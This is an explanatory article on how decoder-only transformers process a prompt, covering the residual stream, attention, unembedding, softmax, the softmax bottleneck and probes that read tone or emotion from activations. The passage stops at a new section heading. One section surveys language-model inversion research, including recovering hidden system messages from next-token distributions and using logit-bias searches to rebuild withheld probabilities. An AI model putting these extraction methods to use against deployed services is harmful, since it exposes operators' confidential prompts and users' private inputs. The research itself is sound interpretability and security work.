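# Reading tone from a transformer's activations, and what its final layer settles about the reply

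## What happens in a transformer between the prompt and the first word of the reply

A large language model is a neural network that takes a text and computes the probability of every possible next piece of text. Most chat models are decoder-only transformers, which turn the text into vectors (lists of numbers), revise these vectors in a series of layers, and derive the probabilities from the result. Anyone with access to the network can record the vectors while it runs. From these recordings, researchers can recover many properties of the prompt, including its tone, meaning its emotional or social manner, such as friendly, hostile, anxious or formal. People disagree about what such a reading shows about the reply, because the reply does not exist yet when the vectors are recorded.

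In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, a chat model made by their employer Anthropic, this complaint: "Your last response was completely unhelpful and I feel like I wasted my time." A short question asking for the model's opinion followed. The model's answer began "I appreciate you being direct with me." The network produced that first "I" in a single pass over the prompt.

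### From text to vectors

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, the units the network operates on. Tokens can be whole words or smaller pieces of words (*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, 2024). For example, the tokenizer might keep "response" whole and split "unhelpful" in two. The complaint is about twenty tokens long, including punctuation.

Each token belongs to a fixed vocabulary, and the network has learned a vector, called an embedding, for each vocabulary entry. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two chat models with public weights, a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, and embeddings of 2,880 numbers. GPT-2-small, a much older OpenAI model that textbooks still use, has 50,257 tokens and embeddings of 768 numbers. The network also needs the order of the tokens. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position in the sequence,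 while the gpt-oss models add position information later by rotating some of the vectors that the attention step compares.

At this stage the vector for "unhelpful" is the same in a complaint as in a dictionary entry. The layers add all the information specific to the complaint.

### Layers and the residual stream

The smaller gpt-oss model has 24 layers and the larger one 36. Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from other positions in the text. The feed-forward part (often "MLP", for multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Each computes a new vector and adds it to the old one. If $h_i^{(\ell)}$ stands for the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, then

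$$\tilde h_i^{(\ell)} = h_i^{(\ell-1)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(\ell)}\big(h_1^{(\ell-1)},\dots,h_i^{(\ell-1)}\big), \qquad h_i^{(\ell)} = \tilde h_i^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(\ell)}\big(\tilde h_i^{(\ell)}\big).$$

Both parts first rescale their input to a standard size (normalisation), which the formulas leave out. In gpt-oss, the feed-forward part consists of many parallel sub-networks called experts (32 per layer in the smaller model), and a small router picks four for each token. The feed-forward part's output is still added in the same way.

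Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named the running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At any depth, it equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. They describe it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself, and what one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them adds something that cancels it. An activation is the value of this vector at one layer and one position for one input. A 30-token prompt produces 720 activations in the smaller gpt-oss model, one for each layer at each position, so anyone who wants to read tone from them must first choose which layers and positions to use.

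### What later positions read from earlier ones

Attention is the only part of the network that moves information between positions, so if irritation in the middle of the message is to affect the first word of the reply, attention has to carry it there. Each layer runs several attention heads side by side. A head multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices and so obtains three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. For position $i$ it takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of each position $j$, scales the results and turns them into weights that sum to one. Its output is the average of the values under those weights:

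$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{p \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_p/\sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j ,$$

where $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors (64 in gpt-oss). Queries and keys thus determine where information comes from, and values determine what arrives. A further matrix brings the output back to the width of the residual stream, and the layer adds it there.

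Sofroniew and colleagues ended all eight prompts in this series with the same words, "What do you think?" The embeddings of those tokens do not depend on whether the user has just complained, lost a job or learned a charming fact about honey. If the vectors at these positions differ in later layers by more than their place in the sequence explains, the difference comes from attention to earlier tokens.

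The sums run only over $j \le i$ because a mask gives every later position a weight of zero. This makes the attention causal, meaning that each position's vector is computed only from that position and earlier ones. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (Pakniyat, 2026) proves that appending a token leaves the vectors at all earlier positions unchanged in every layer. The vector at "Your", the first word of the complaint, therefore holds no information about the word "unhelpful" in any layer, but the vector at the full stop can hold information about the whole sentence.

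Earlier vectors never change, so the software can store their keys and values in a key-value cache and reuse them. After the model produces a token, the software appends it to the text and runs the layers for only that new position, where attention uses the cached keys and values of everything before it. The prompt remains available in this form throughout the reply.

Layer $\ell$ computes its keys and values from the vectors as they stood after layer $\ell-1$, so the last layer's output never enters any key or value. At the end of the prompt, the network normalises this output, the final-layer vector, and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix to get one score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. The final-layer vector can influence the rest of the reply only through the token chosen from those probabilities. Activations from earlier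 layers at the same position can also influence the reply through the keys and values computed from them, which later positions can read.

### The chat template and the last prompt token

So far we have treated the prompt as a bare message, but a chat model receives it with added formatting. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, which maintains the most widely used software library for open models, explains that a conversation is still one sequence of tokens for the network to continue. A chat template turns the list of messages into that sequence and adds control tokens that mark where each message begins and ends and who sent it. For many models, it also adds tokens at the very end to mark the start of the assistant's turn. Without them, Hugging Face warns, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it, which in our example could mean adding another grievance.

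The last prompt token is the final token of this whole sequence. In the format that Sofroniew and colleagues used, it is the colon after "Assistant". It is a natural place to take a reading because it is the only position that can draw on the whole prompt. It is also the only position whose final-layer vector the network uses to predict a new token, since the tokens after all the other positions are already in the prompt. Where the template supplies the same last token for every prompt, that token's embedding is also the same, so differences between two activations there come from the preceding text and its length.

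Templates differ even between models built on the same base. For example, Hugging Face compares two descendants of Mistral-7B that use different control tokens. Some models have no opener, so the last prompt token is whatever closes the user's message. In gpt-oss, every other layer restricts attention to a window of 128 tokens, so after a long conversation only the remaining layers connect the last prompt token directly with the beginning.

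A bigger complication is that the first token a model generates may come long before the first word the user sees. According to OpenAI's guide to the gpt-oss format, the prompt ends with the word "assistant" after a marker that opens a message. The model's output then begins with another marker, for the channel, and often continues with written reasoning before the answer. The first generated token is therefore a piece of formatting, and it will be much the same whether the user is furious or delighted. A reading at the last prompt token is a different measurement from one just before the first visible word, because by then the network has also processed any reasoning it wrote.

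### The user's tone, the reply's tone and the model's tendency

If a reading at the last prompt token does vary with tone, it could reflect the user's tone, the tone of the reply, or the model's general tendency to reply in a certain tone. In the example, the user is irritated and Claude Sonnet 4.5's reply is calm and rather conciliatory. A single reply cannot establish whether the model generally answers irritated users calmly. That depends on what it does over repeated samples and variants of the prompt, which is roughly what a disposition means here. The user's tone is already in the prompt, but the model has yet to produce the reply, whose tone may differ if the same prompt is run twice. The tendency, if there is one, holds across many such replies.

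The user's emotion and the emotion of the reply are hard to tell apart in ordinary conversations, because good news tends to get a cheerful answer. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight prompts in which the user's emotion differed from the one expected in the reply. They measured a range of emotions at the full stop near the end of the user's message and again at the colon after "Assistant". The two sets of readings hardly correlated (r = 0.11), and the reading for "loving" was higher at the colon in all eight cases. Because the study used only eight prompts, all chosen for this mismatch, the correlation does not show how far the two emotions differ in everyday use. It does show that researchers can find different emotions in the same prompt depending on whether they read at the full stop or at the colon.

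The tone of a reply can also differ from the tone of the prompt. *ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly* (2025) reports on 156 prompts to GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. Of these, 52 were phrased negatively, and most of the answers to them were neutral (58%) or positive (28%). Those percentages leave 14% for negative answers, but the paper counts 14 negative answers, which is 27% of the 52. With either figure, most negative prompts did not get a negative answer. However, GPT-4 rated the tone of its own answers, which is a weak way to measure it.

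Identifying a general tendency requires many conversations. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) examined dialogues from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges between people and chatbots, and found that the models adapted their language to the users more than the users adapted to the models. This is compatible with the GPT-4 result, where the model failed to follow the user into negativity, because a model could well adapt to someone's style of language without sharing their mood. Anyone who claims that a model "mirrors the user's tone" needs to specify whether they mean style or mood.

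### Probes, directions and three views of a reading

A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train on labeled activations to predict the label (say, "hostile") of a new activation. A property lies along a direction if activations that extend further along one fixed vector correspond to more of the property. The reading is then a single number, the activation's projection onto that vector.

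Everything in the residual stream is a sum, and Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as having a "deeply linear structure". *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short technical note, argues that the additions alone do not guarantee such directions. If a vector for friendliness is added at layer 10, layers 11 onwards receive a different input and respond to it in non-linear ways, so the result at layer 20 is not simply the old activation plus friendliness. The note accepts that adding directions seems to work in some cases and to some extent, but treats this as an experimental finding that must be shown case by case. That seems right, since knowing that the layers add their outputs together doesn't tell us how any of them encodes irritation.

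The vector has room for information about more than the next word. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, examined eighteen open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters and found that most directions in the residual stream align only weakly with the direction that represents the predicted token. Interfering with these weakly aligned directions still damaged the text that followed. An activation could therefore carry information about the user's irritation even when the next token is formatting.

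Researchers can interpret a high score from a probe at the last prompt token in three ways. First, the model may represent the prompt's tone and use that representation to compute its output. Second, the model may have already prepared its reply, or at least the reply's style, so that the probe detects something about the text to come. The third interpretation assumes the least: processing the prompt determines only the next token's probabilities, and the rest of the reply takes shape as each sampled token is added to the text.

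## How the final-layer vector fixes the next-token distribution

All three interpretations share the same account of the last step, in which the network turns the final-layer vector into the next-token distribution. The step is short, and the same vector always gives the same probabilities. The only randomness is in how the software then draws a token from them.

### Normalisation and logits

Let $h$ be the final-layer vector, $D$ the number of entries in it (the model's width) and $V$ the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The network first normalises $h$. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, describes how three families of open models do this. Llama and Qwen use RMSNorm, which divides each entry by the root mean square of all the entries and multiplies the result by a learned weight $\gamma_j$:

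$$s(h)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{j} h_j^2+\epsilon},\qquad u_j=\gamma_j\,\frac{h_j}{s(h)}.$$

The constant $\epsilon$ is tiny and only prevents division by zero. Pythia, a family of research models, uses LayerNorm, which first subtracts the mean of the entries and at the end adds a learned constant to each. With either method, doubling every entry of $h$ leaves $u$ practically unchanged, so the next token depends on the proportions among the entries of the final-layer vector and hardly at all on its overall length.

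The unembedding matrix $W$ has one row for every token in the vocabulary, which in Llama-3.1-8B makes 128,256 rows of 4,096 numbers each. Multiplying it by $u$ gives the logits:

$$z = Wu + b, \qquad\text{or, for a single token } t,\qquad z_t = w_t\cdot u + b_t .$$

Here $w_t$ is the token's row, and $b_t$ is a bias, a fixed constant that only some models have. The dot product $w_t\cdot u$ multiplies each entry of the row by the matching entry of $u$ and adds the products. It is large when $u$ points in roughly the same direction as the row, and negative when $u$ points the opposite way.

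Training fixes the rows, so they are the same for a complaint and a thank-you note. A user's irritation can change the first token of the reply only by changing $u$. Researchers sometimes multiply activations from earlier layers by the same matrix, but the network uses the matrix this way only at the end.

### Softmax and temperature

With a temperature $T$ included, the softmax formula is

$$p_t=\frac{\exp(z_t/T)}{\sum_{v=1}^{V}\exp(z_v/T)} .$$

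The temperature $T$ is a setting in the sampling software. At $T=1$, the formula gives the probabilities the model learned to produce in training. A lower temperature concentrates the probability on the top tokens and a higher one spreads it out, but neither changes the tokens' ranking. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, is the limit as $T$ approaches zero. Many programs also cut off part of the distribution before they sample. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. Both then rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1.

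The ratio of two probabilities is simpler than the probabilities themselves, because the denominator cancels. The logarithm of this ratio (the log-odds) for two tokens $t$ and $t'$ is

$$\log\frac{p_t}{p_{t'}}=\frac{z_t-z_{t'}}{T}=\frac{(w_t-w_{t'})\cdot u+b_t-b_{t'}}{T}.$$

To find whether "Sorry" or "Great" is the more likely first word, and by what factor, we need only the difference between their two rows and the difference between their biases. The other hundred thousand tokens affect how probable each word is, but not the ratio of the two probabilities. For the same reason, adding the same amount to every logit does not change the distribution.

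### A three-token example

Suppose a model has width three, no bias and a vocabulary of three tokens. For some prompt, the normalised vector is $u=(1,2,5)$.

| Token | Row of $W$ | Logit | $T=0.5$ | $T=1$ | $T=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Sorry | (−1, 0, 0) | −1 | 0.002 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| The | (0, 1, 0) | 2 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.55 |

At $T=1$, the log-odds of "Great" against "Sorry" are $1-(-1)=2$, which makes "Great" $e^2\approx 7.4$ times as probable. Only the first entry of $u$ affects this ratio. If that entry were −1 instead of 1, "Sorry" would be $e^2$ times as probable as "Great".

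The third entry has no effect on the logits, because all three rows have a zero there. Changing it from 5 to −5 leaves every logit and every probability the same. If this entry were positive for friendly users and negative for irritated ones, a probe on $u$ could read the user's mood from it without error, even though the entry doesn't affect the next-token distribution.

A reward model, which uses the same kind of vector to score the quality of a finished answer, is often a language model with a single row of weights in place of the unembedding (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*). Developers train that row together with the rest of the network, so a good reward model doesn't show that the vector contained the score before this training.

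The example starts from $u$, the vector after normalisation. If $(1,2,5)$ were instead the vector before an RMSNorm with all weights equal to one, changing 5 to −5 would still have no effect, since the root mean square would stay the same. Changing 5 to 50 would have an effect, because the network would then divide the first two entries by a much larger number. The three probabilities would go from 0.34, 0.18 and 0.47 to about a third each. An entry that every row multiplies by zero can therefore still make the model less certain, much as a higher temperature would.

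Real models use this indirect route. Xu cites *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, a 2024 paper by Stolfo and colleagues on units that write into directions the unembedding barely maps to logits. About 80% of these units' effect on the output went through the normalisation scale in GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 7B, and about 40% in Pythia.

### Directions that the unembedding amplifies weakly

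Changing $u$ along one direction has no effect in the toy example because every row of the matrix is zero there. For the same thing to happen in Llama-3.1-8B, all 128,256 rows would need the same component along some direction in a 4,096-dimensional space. That is unlikely with far more tokens than dimensions. $W$ usually has full rank, so every change in $u$ changes at least some logits.

However, some changes to $u$ move the logits much less than others. A singular value decomposition of $W$ gives $D$ perpendicular directions, each with a singular value that measures how far the logits move, over the whole vocabulary, when $u$ moves one unit along that direction. Xu computed the singular values for ten models, after folding the normalisation weights into $W$ and removing the part of the logits that all tokens share. Only the two Qwen3 models had singular values close to zero, two in the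 8B model and three in the 1.7B model. These come from entries whose normalisation weight $\gamma_j$ is almost zero.

These few directions are the closest real counterpart to the 5 in the example, and document vectors vary substantially along them. Xu looked at how the vectors of individual documents deviate from the average within the weakest 5% of directions. In Qwen3-8B, the two near-zero directions accounted for 43% of the squared length of that deviation, and in Qwen3-1.7B the three accounted for 38%. The experiment did not address what these directions encode.

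For the rest of the weakest 5% of directions, the mean squared singular value is 0.31 to 0.41 times the average over all directions, so a typical step along them still moves the logits a little more than half as far as a typical step elsewhere.

Xu tested whether a change that moves the logits less also changes the prediction less. Xu ran each model on 1,536 web documents, cut to 128 tokens, and took the final-layer vector at the last token. Xu then sorted the directions by singular value and split them into twenty bands of equal size. In 1,024 of the documents, Xu replaced the content of the weakest band with its average over the other 512, which erased the document-specific content there. For comparison, Xu made the same replacement in eight randomly chosen subspaces of the same size and rescaled these changes to the length of the weakest-band change.

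The changes in the weakest band moved the logits less than the random changes did, as expected, but they changed the prediction several times as much. In Qwen3-8B, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another, was 3.5 times as large as for the random changes. In Qwen3-1.7B, it was 4.1 times as large. Without the near-zero directions, these ratios rose to 7.7 and 8.5. Across the ten models, the changes in the weakest band altered the most probable token in 25 to 48% of documents, while the random changes did so in 10 to 29%.

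The explanation lies in which tokens move. If $\delta_t$ is the change in token $t$'s logit, the total movement $M$ of the logits and the approximate change $F$ in the prediction (accurate for small changes) are sums over the same pairs of tokens with different weights:

$$M=\frac{1}{V}\sum_{t<t'}(\delta_t-\delta_{t'})^2,\qquad F=\frac12\sum_{t<t'}p_t\,p_{t'}\,(\delta_t-\delta_{t'})^2 .$$

$M$ counts all pairs equally, and nearly all pairs in a large vocabulary involve tokens that have almost no chance of coming next. $F$ weights each pair by the product of the two tokens' probabilities, so it depends almost entirely on the few plausible candidates. Xu's example is "She poured the milk into the", where "cup" and "glass" might each have a probability of one half. Raising one token's logit by $\epsilon$ and lowering the other's by $\epsilon$ gives $M=2\epsilon^2$ and $F=\epsilon^2/2$. Making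 the same change to the logits of two implausible tokens gives the same $M$, but $F$ is nearly zero.

A direction is weak in the singular-value sense if the vocabulary as a whole varies little along it, but the two leading candidates may still differ a lot along it. Xu found that they often do. The weakest 5% of directions held several times 5% of the squared difference between the rows of the two most probable tokens. Xu also replaced a document's content in the weakest band with that of another document whose top token was the first document's runner-up. In nine of the ten models, this moved the log-odds of the two candidates further towards their value in the second document than random replacements did.

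The effect varies widely across documents. For the median document, erasing the weakest band worsened the prediction of the actual next token about as much as a random change of the same length. The 10% of documents with the most damage beyond that of the random change accounted for at least 63% of the total excess. Previous studies also reported much milder results. Xu, Joshi and colleagues (2025) removed the smallest 5 to 15% of singular values and found task accuracy largely unchanged. Task accuracy is a coarser measure than next-token probabilities, so both findings can be right.

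Even if irritation lies along a direction that the unembedding amplifies weakly, the choice between "Sorry" and "Great" as the first token could still depend on it. To measure that influence, a researcher has to change the vector and compute the new probabilities. Xu ran the models on ordinary web text and code without a chat template, so it is still unknown how much the weak directions matter at the last prompt token of a conversation.

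### The softmax bottleneck

The model's width also limits which distributions it can produce. Suppose we narrow the three-token model so that $u$ is a single number and the rows for "Great", "Sorry" and "The" are 1, −1 and 0. The logits are then $u$, $-u$ and 0. No value of $u$ makes both "Great" and "Sorry" more probable than "The", even though that would be a sensible prediction when the reply is likely to open with one or the other. No value of $u$ makes "The" the single most probable token either.

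The general version concerns many prompts at once. Take $N$ prompts and stack their normalised vectors as the rows of a matrix $U$ with $N$ rows and $D$ columns. Without a bias, the logits for all the prompts form the matrix $UW^\top$, with $N$ rows and $V$ columns. The rank of a matrix is the number of its rows that are independent, in the sense that none is a weighted sum of the others, and a product of this form has rank at most $D$. To get log-probabilities at $T=1$, softmax subtracts one constant from each row, which can raise the rank by at most one. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, state the two bounds together:

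$$\operatorname{rank}(UW^\top)\le D,\qquad \operatorname{rank}(\log P)\le D+1 .$$

In a model with a width of 4,096, the logits for every prompt are a weighted sum of the same 4,096 patterns.

Yang, Dai and colleagues named this limit in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017). They suspected that natural language has no such simple structure, because the likely next words depend on the context in too many different ways. Many logit matrices produce the true distributions, since adding a constant to any row changes nothing, but the ranks of these matrices differ by at most one. *MultiHashFormer* (2026) restates the proof. If the true distributions need a rank well above $D$, no model of width $D$ can match them, however well the layers below process the text. Yang, Dai and colleagues proposed computing several softmax distributions and averaging them. This raises the rank, but *The Quantum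 Shortcut* (2026) points out that with $K$ distributions the readout takes $K$ times as much computation.

Most models kept the single softmax. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) cites several studies that found the bottleneck to be a partial limitation in practice. Evidence against its being the main one comes from Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*. For a context that occurs in the training data, Izzo counted which tokens follow it and how often:

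$$p_{\text{emp}}(x_{k+1}\mid x_{1:k})=\frac{\text{count}(x_{1:k+1})}{\text{count}(x_{1:k})}.$$

A model with unlimited flexibility would reach its lowest possible training loss by reproducing these frequencies exactly. Izzo compared them with the predictions of Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on about 84,000 contexts chosen to vary in length and frequency. The predictions matched the data almost perfectly for about a fifth of the contexts but differed widely from it for many others.

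To test how much of this gap the bottleneck could explain, Izzo removed the transformer and kept only the rank limit. Each context got its own vector of 2,560 numbers, the width of the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia, and a new matrix replaced the unembedding. Izzo trained the vectors and the matrix to match the empirical frequencies. They matched the data far more closely than even the largest Pythia models did. A width of 2,560 was therefore enough for these contexts, but the transformer did not make full use of it.

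Izzo cautions that the low-rank structure may not persist in a larger sample, because the free fit had to match only 84,000 contexts, while the transformers made about 300 billion predictions in training. Half of these contexts may also be easy for a narrow readout, because a single continuation clearly dominates in the training data. Godey and Artzi argue that the rank limit leaves greedy decoding unaffected in theory, because it does not restrict which token can be the most probable. The bottleneck should matter most where several continuations are plausible, and Izzo's models did have trouble there. Among contexts that occur at least 10,000 times, the 12-billion-parameter model's error rose steeply with the entropy of the empirical distribution, a measure of how evenly the distribution spreads over different tokens (rank correlation 0.81).

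Godey and Artzi suggest why models might fall short of what their width allows. In training, the error signal starts as one number per vocabulary token, and the unembedding compresses it to $D$ numbers before it reaches the layers below. On this view, the narrow readout mainly makes learning harder, even where it could express the right answer. This explanation fits Izzo's result, although Izzo did not test it.

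Both bounds compare distributions across prompts. Narashiman, Venkatramanan and Seshadri (2026), in *The Geometry of Language Model Logits*, looked for regularities within a single distribution. They took ten models from four families, none with more than about three billion parameters, and ran them on ten books with 128 tokens of context at a time. When they sorted the logits from highest to lowest, the logit at rank $r$ closely followed

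$$z_{(r)}\approx\mu-\alpha\log r ,$$

where $\mu$ varies with the context and $\alpha$ is the slope. Under softmax at $T=1$, this means that a token's probability falls as $r^{-\alpha}$. With $\alpha=1.5$, the token at rank 1,000 would have about one thirty-thousandth of the top token's probability.

Much of this pattern is unrelated to language, since sorted random numbers from a normal distribution fit the same kind of line about equally well. Training changes the slope, which is about 0.2 in an untrained model and between 1.4 and 1.7 in trained ones. Steeper slopes are only loosely associated with more confident predictions (the correlation with entropy is −0.33).

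Narashiman and colleagues could rebuild nearly the whole sorted distribution from the top 500 logits and two fitted numbers, $\mu$ and $\alpha$. The reconstruction gives the probability at each rank, but beyond the top 500 it doesn't show which token holds which rank. The probabilities at these lower ranks are similar from one prompt to the next, so any information this part of the distribution contains about the prompt must be mostly in the order of the tokens.

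### What the distribution keeps of the prompt

The bottleneck has a convenient consequence for anyone who wants to work backwards. If all the logits depend on only $D$ numbers, then a small part of the distribution is enough to recover those numbers. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*. Pick one token $r$ as a reference and subtract its log-probability from that of another token $t$. For a model without biases at $T=1$, the log-odds formula gives

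$$\log p_t-\log p_r=(w_t-w_r)\cdot u .$$

Each additional token adds one linear equation for $u$. $D+1$ well-chosen tokens give $D$ equations for $D$ unknowns, which anyone who knows $W$ can solve. Someone who doesn't know $W$ can still obtain $u$ up to a fixed linear transformation, which is good enough as input for another neural network. In the three-token example, this procedure recovers the 1 and the 2 but cannot recover the 5.

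In exact arithmetic, the full next-token distribution and the vector $u$ contain the same information, apart from directions that the unembedding ignores. But software stores probabilities with limited precision, so directions with very small singular values are hard to recover in practice. Nazir and colleagues ran into a related problem when the tokens they picked had almost linearly dependent rows. They solved it by choosing tokens at random and using a hundred more than the minimum.

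Although $u$ is used only to predict one token, it can still contain information about the prompt. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) took 100 Wikipedia passages, replaced one word in the first sentence of each with a synonym, and compared the next-token distributions before and after at increasing distances from the swap. The Kullback–Leibler divergence shrank to nothing with distance, but the stored probabilities still differed when compared bit by bit. The original word no longer affected which tokens were likely, but it still affected the probabilities of very unlikely ones.

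They then trained a second language model to reconstruct prompts from such distributions. They trained it on about 2.3 million instructions, and its input was a single next-token distribution from Llama-2 7B, without any generated text. For the chat version of Llama-2 7B, 23.4% of reconstructions on held-out instructions matched the prompt exactly. The average token F1 score, which combines the share of reconstructed tokens that are correct with the share of the original tokens recovered, was 76 out of 100. When the second model made errors, it often substituted something similar. For example, it reconstructed a prompt for an essay on the importance of emotions in decision-making as one for an essay on the importance of empathy.

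A sampled token preserves much less. It identifies one entry in the vocabulary, which is at most 17 bits for Llama-3.1-8B, and a token that was nearly certain in advance provides almost no information. If the reply begins with "The", as it does 71% of the time in the three-token example, a reader learns that "The" was possible but can't tell whether "Great" or "Sorry" was the next most likely word. Morris and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct prompts from sampled text, giving it a whole output instead of one token. It never recovered a prompt exactly, but its reconstructions shared many words with the prompts, with a token F1 score of 65.

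Reconstruction was also poor after top-k or top-p sampling, which set most probabilities to zero, until Morris and colleagues restored nearly the whole distribution. It got worse at temperatures above or below 1 as well. Unlike truncation, a known temperature only divides all log-odds by the same number, which exact arithmetic could undo. The drop probably came from rounding and from using a reconstruction model trained on distributions at $T=1$.

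Users can sometimes recover the probabilities even when a service withholds them. Some services let users add a bonus to a chosen token's logit. A user can search for the smallest bonus that makes this token the model's top choice, which gives the gap between its logit and the highest one. Morris and colleagues repeated this search for every token to reconstruct the distribution from text output alone.

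Nazir and colleagues extended the method to several steps of generation. With one distribution as input, their exact recovery rate for Llama 2 Chat was 24.3%, about the same as before. When they trained on the first 32 steps and tested on 64, the rate rose to 51.1%. Llama 3 Instruct, a newer model, was harder to invert (32.6% with 32 steps), and the hidden system messages that developers place before a conversation were even harder to recover. For prompts from a dataset of human conversations with AI assistants, which are closer to the complaint in the earlier example, the rate was 1.5% from one step and 13.0% from 64.

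Recovering prompts from text alone also works better than the 2023 result suggested. In Nazir and colleagues' comparison, a text-based method by Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024) recovered 21.1% of the Llama 2 Chat prompts exactly, close to the rate for a single next-token distribution. Later papers continue this work. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) distinguishes an attacker who sees one output from one who can collect many, and *PTP* (2026) trains a model to generate the prompt backwards from the reversed response.

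None of these studies measured how well tone could be recovered, but one of Nazir and colleagues' examples comes close. Their method recovered much of a prompt from the first few distributions, but recovered the words "felt" and "afraid" only after several more steps. Sometimes such a word became recoverable once the model had written something related, as when "fear" in the output made "afraid" in the prompt recoverable. The first distribution may have contained traces of both words that the method missed. But the network also computes a new final-layer vector at each later step, with fresh access to the prompt through attention, so information about the user's fear could reach the output at step ten without having been readable at step one.

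## How tone is read from the activations

Reconstructing a prompt from next-token distributions uses only the information that gets through the unembedding. A probe bypasses the unembedding and takes the activations as input. To build a probe for tone, researchers start with texts whose tone they already know.

### From labelled texts to a score

Suppose we have 500 friendly prompts and 500 hostile ones, and for each prompt we keep the activation at the last prompt token in layer 20. The simplest probe uses only the averages of the two groups. If $\bar h_+$ is the mean friendly activation and $\bar h_-$ the mean hostile one, the direction $d$, the midpoint $m$ and the score $s$ of a new activation $h$ are

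$$d=\bar h_+-\bar h_-,\qquad m=\tfrac12(\bar h_++\bar h_-),\qquad s(h)=d\cdot(h-m).$$

The score is positive if $h$ lies closer to the friendly average than to the hostile one. Dividing it by the length of $d$ gives the projection, which is the distance from the midpoint along $d$. Dividing by the length of $h-m$ as well gives the cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between $h-m$ and $d$.

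Logistic regression is the most common alternative. It models the probability that a text is friendly as

$$P(\text{friendly}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

and chooses $w$ and $b$ to make the correct labels as probable as possible, usually with a penalty on large values of $w$. The quantity $w\cdot h+b$ is again a projection onto a fixed direction, apart from scale and a constant. The two methods differ in how they choose the direction. Logistic regression takes into account how individual activations scatter around the averages, so it can rely less on features that vary a lot within both groups.

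This flexibility also lets the probe overfit. With 1,000 texts and 4,096 numbers per activation, some direction will almost always separate the two groups perfectly, even if we assign the labels at random. The penalty limits overfitting, and testing the probe on texts left out of training reveals it.

The labels also determine what the probe learns. In *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, Zhang and Zhong (2025) assembled about 400,000 short texts in the style of Reddit comments and sorted them into seven classes: anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and neutral. A language model, Qwen3-32B, assigned the classes, rewrote neutral comments to add emotion, and wrote some 60,000 new comments. One of the paper's examples of "sadness" reads "they're all so beautiful!!!! you're amazing!!" A probe trained on this data learns to predict the labels Qwen3-32B assigns, and its accuracy measures how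 often it agrees with them. Zhang and Zhong acknowledge the circularity, since several of the models they probed belong to the same family as Qwen3-32B.

### Anthropic's recipe for 171 emotions

Sofroniew and colleagues generated labelled stories instead of classifying existing texts. They listed 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate", and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write one-paragraph stories in which a character experiences a given emotion. For each emotion, the model wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics, or 1,200 stories per emotion and about 205,000 in total. Each story's label is the emotion specified in its prompt. The researchers read ten stories for each of thirty emotions to check that the emotion was present.

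They then ran the stories through the same model and recorded the residual stream at every layer. Within a story of $n$ tokens, they averaged the activations from the 50th token onwards, because the emotion should be apparent by then. They averaged these story vectors over all stories for an emotion $e$, which gives $\bar h_e$, and subtracted the mean across emotions:

$$\bar h_{\text{story}}=\frac{1}{n-49}\sum_{i=50}^{n}h_i^{(\ell)},\qquad v_e=\bar h_e-\frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'}\bar h_{e'} .$$

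This is a difference of means with all the emotions as the comparison group. Features that every story shares, such as being a short piece of fiction about a character, cancel out. The effects of topic should mostly cancel too, because each emotion appears with the same 100 topics.

The directions still responded to things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, Sofroniew and colleagues recorded activations on emotionally neutral transcripts and computed their principal components, which are the perpendicular directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They took the top components $p_1,\dots,p_K$ that together explained 50% of the variance and removed them from each emotion vector:

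$$\hat v_e=v_e-\sum_{k=1}^{K}(v_e\cdot p_k)\,p_k .$$

The score of a new activation is its projection onto $\hat v_e$. For most experiments, the team used a single layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

The last correction smoothed some of the fluctuation from token to token but did not change the qualitative findings. When the researchers projected the training stories back onto the directions, the scores were generally highest where the story expressed or implied the emotion. A direction that tracked some constant feature of the "sad" stories would have scored more evenly throughout. Sofroniew and colleagues still expect that some confounds from the generated stories remain.

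### When a tone direction also measures length

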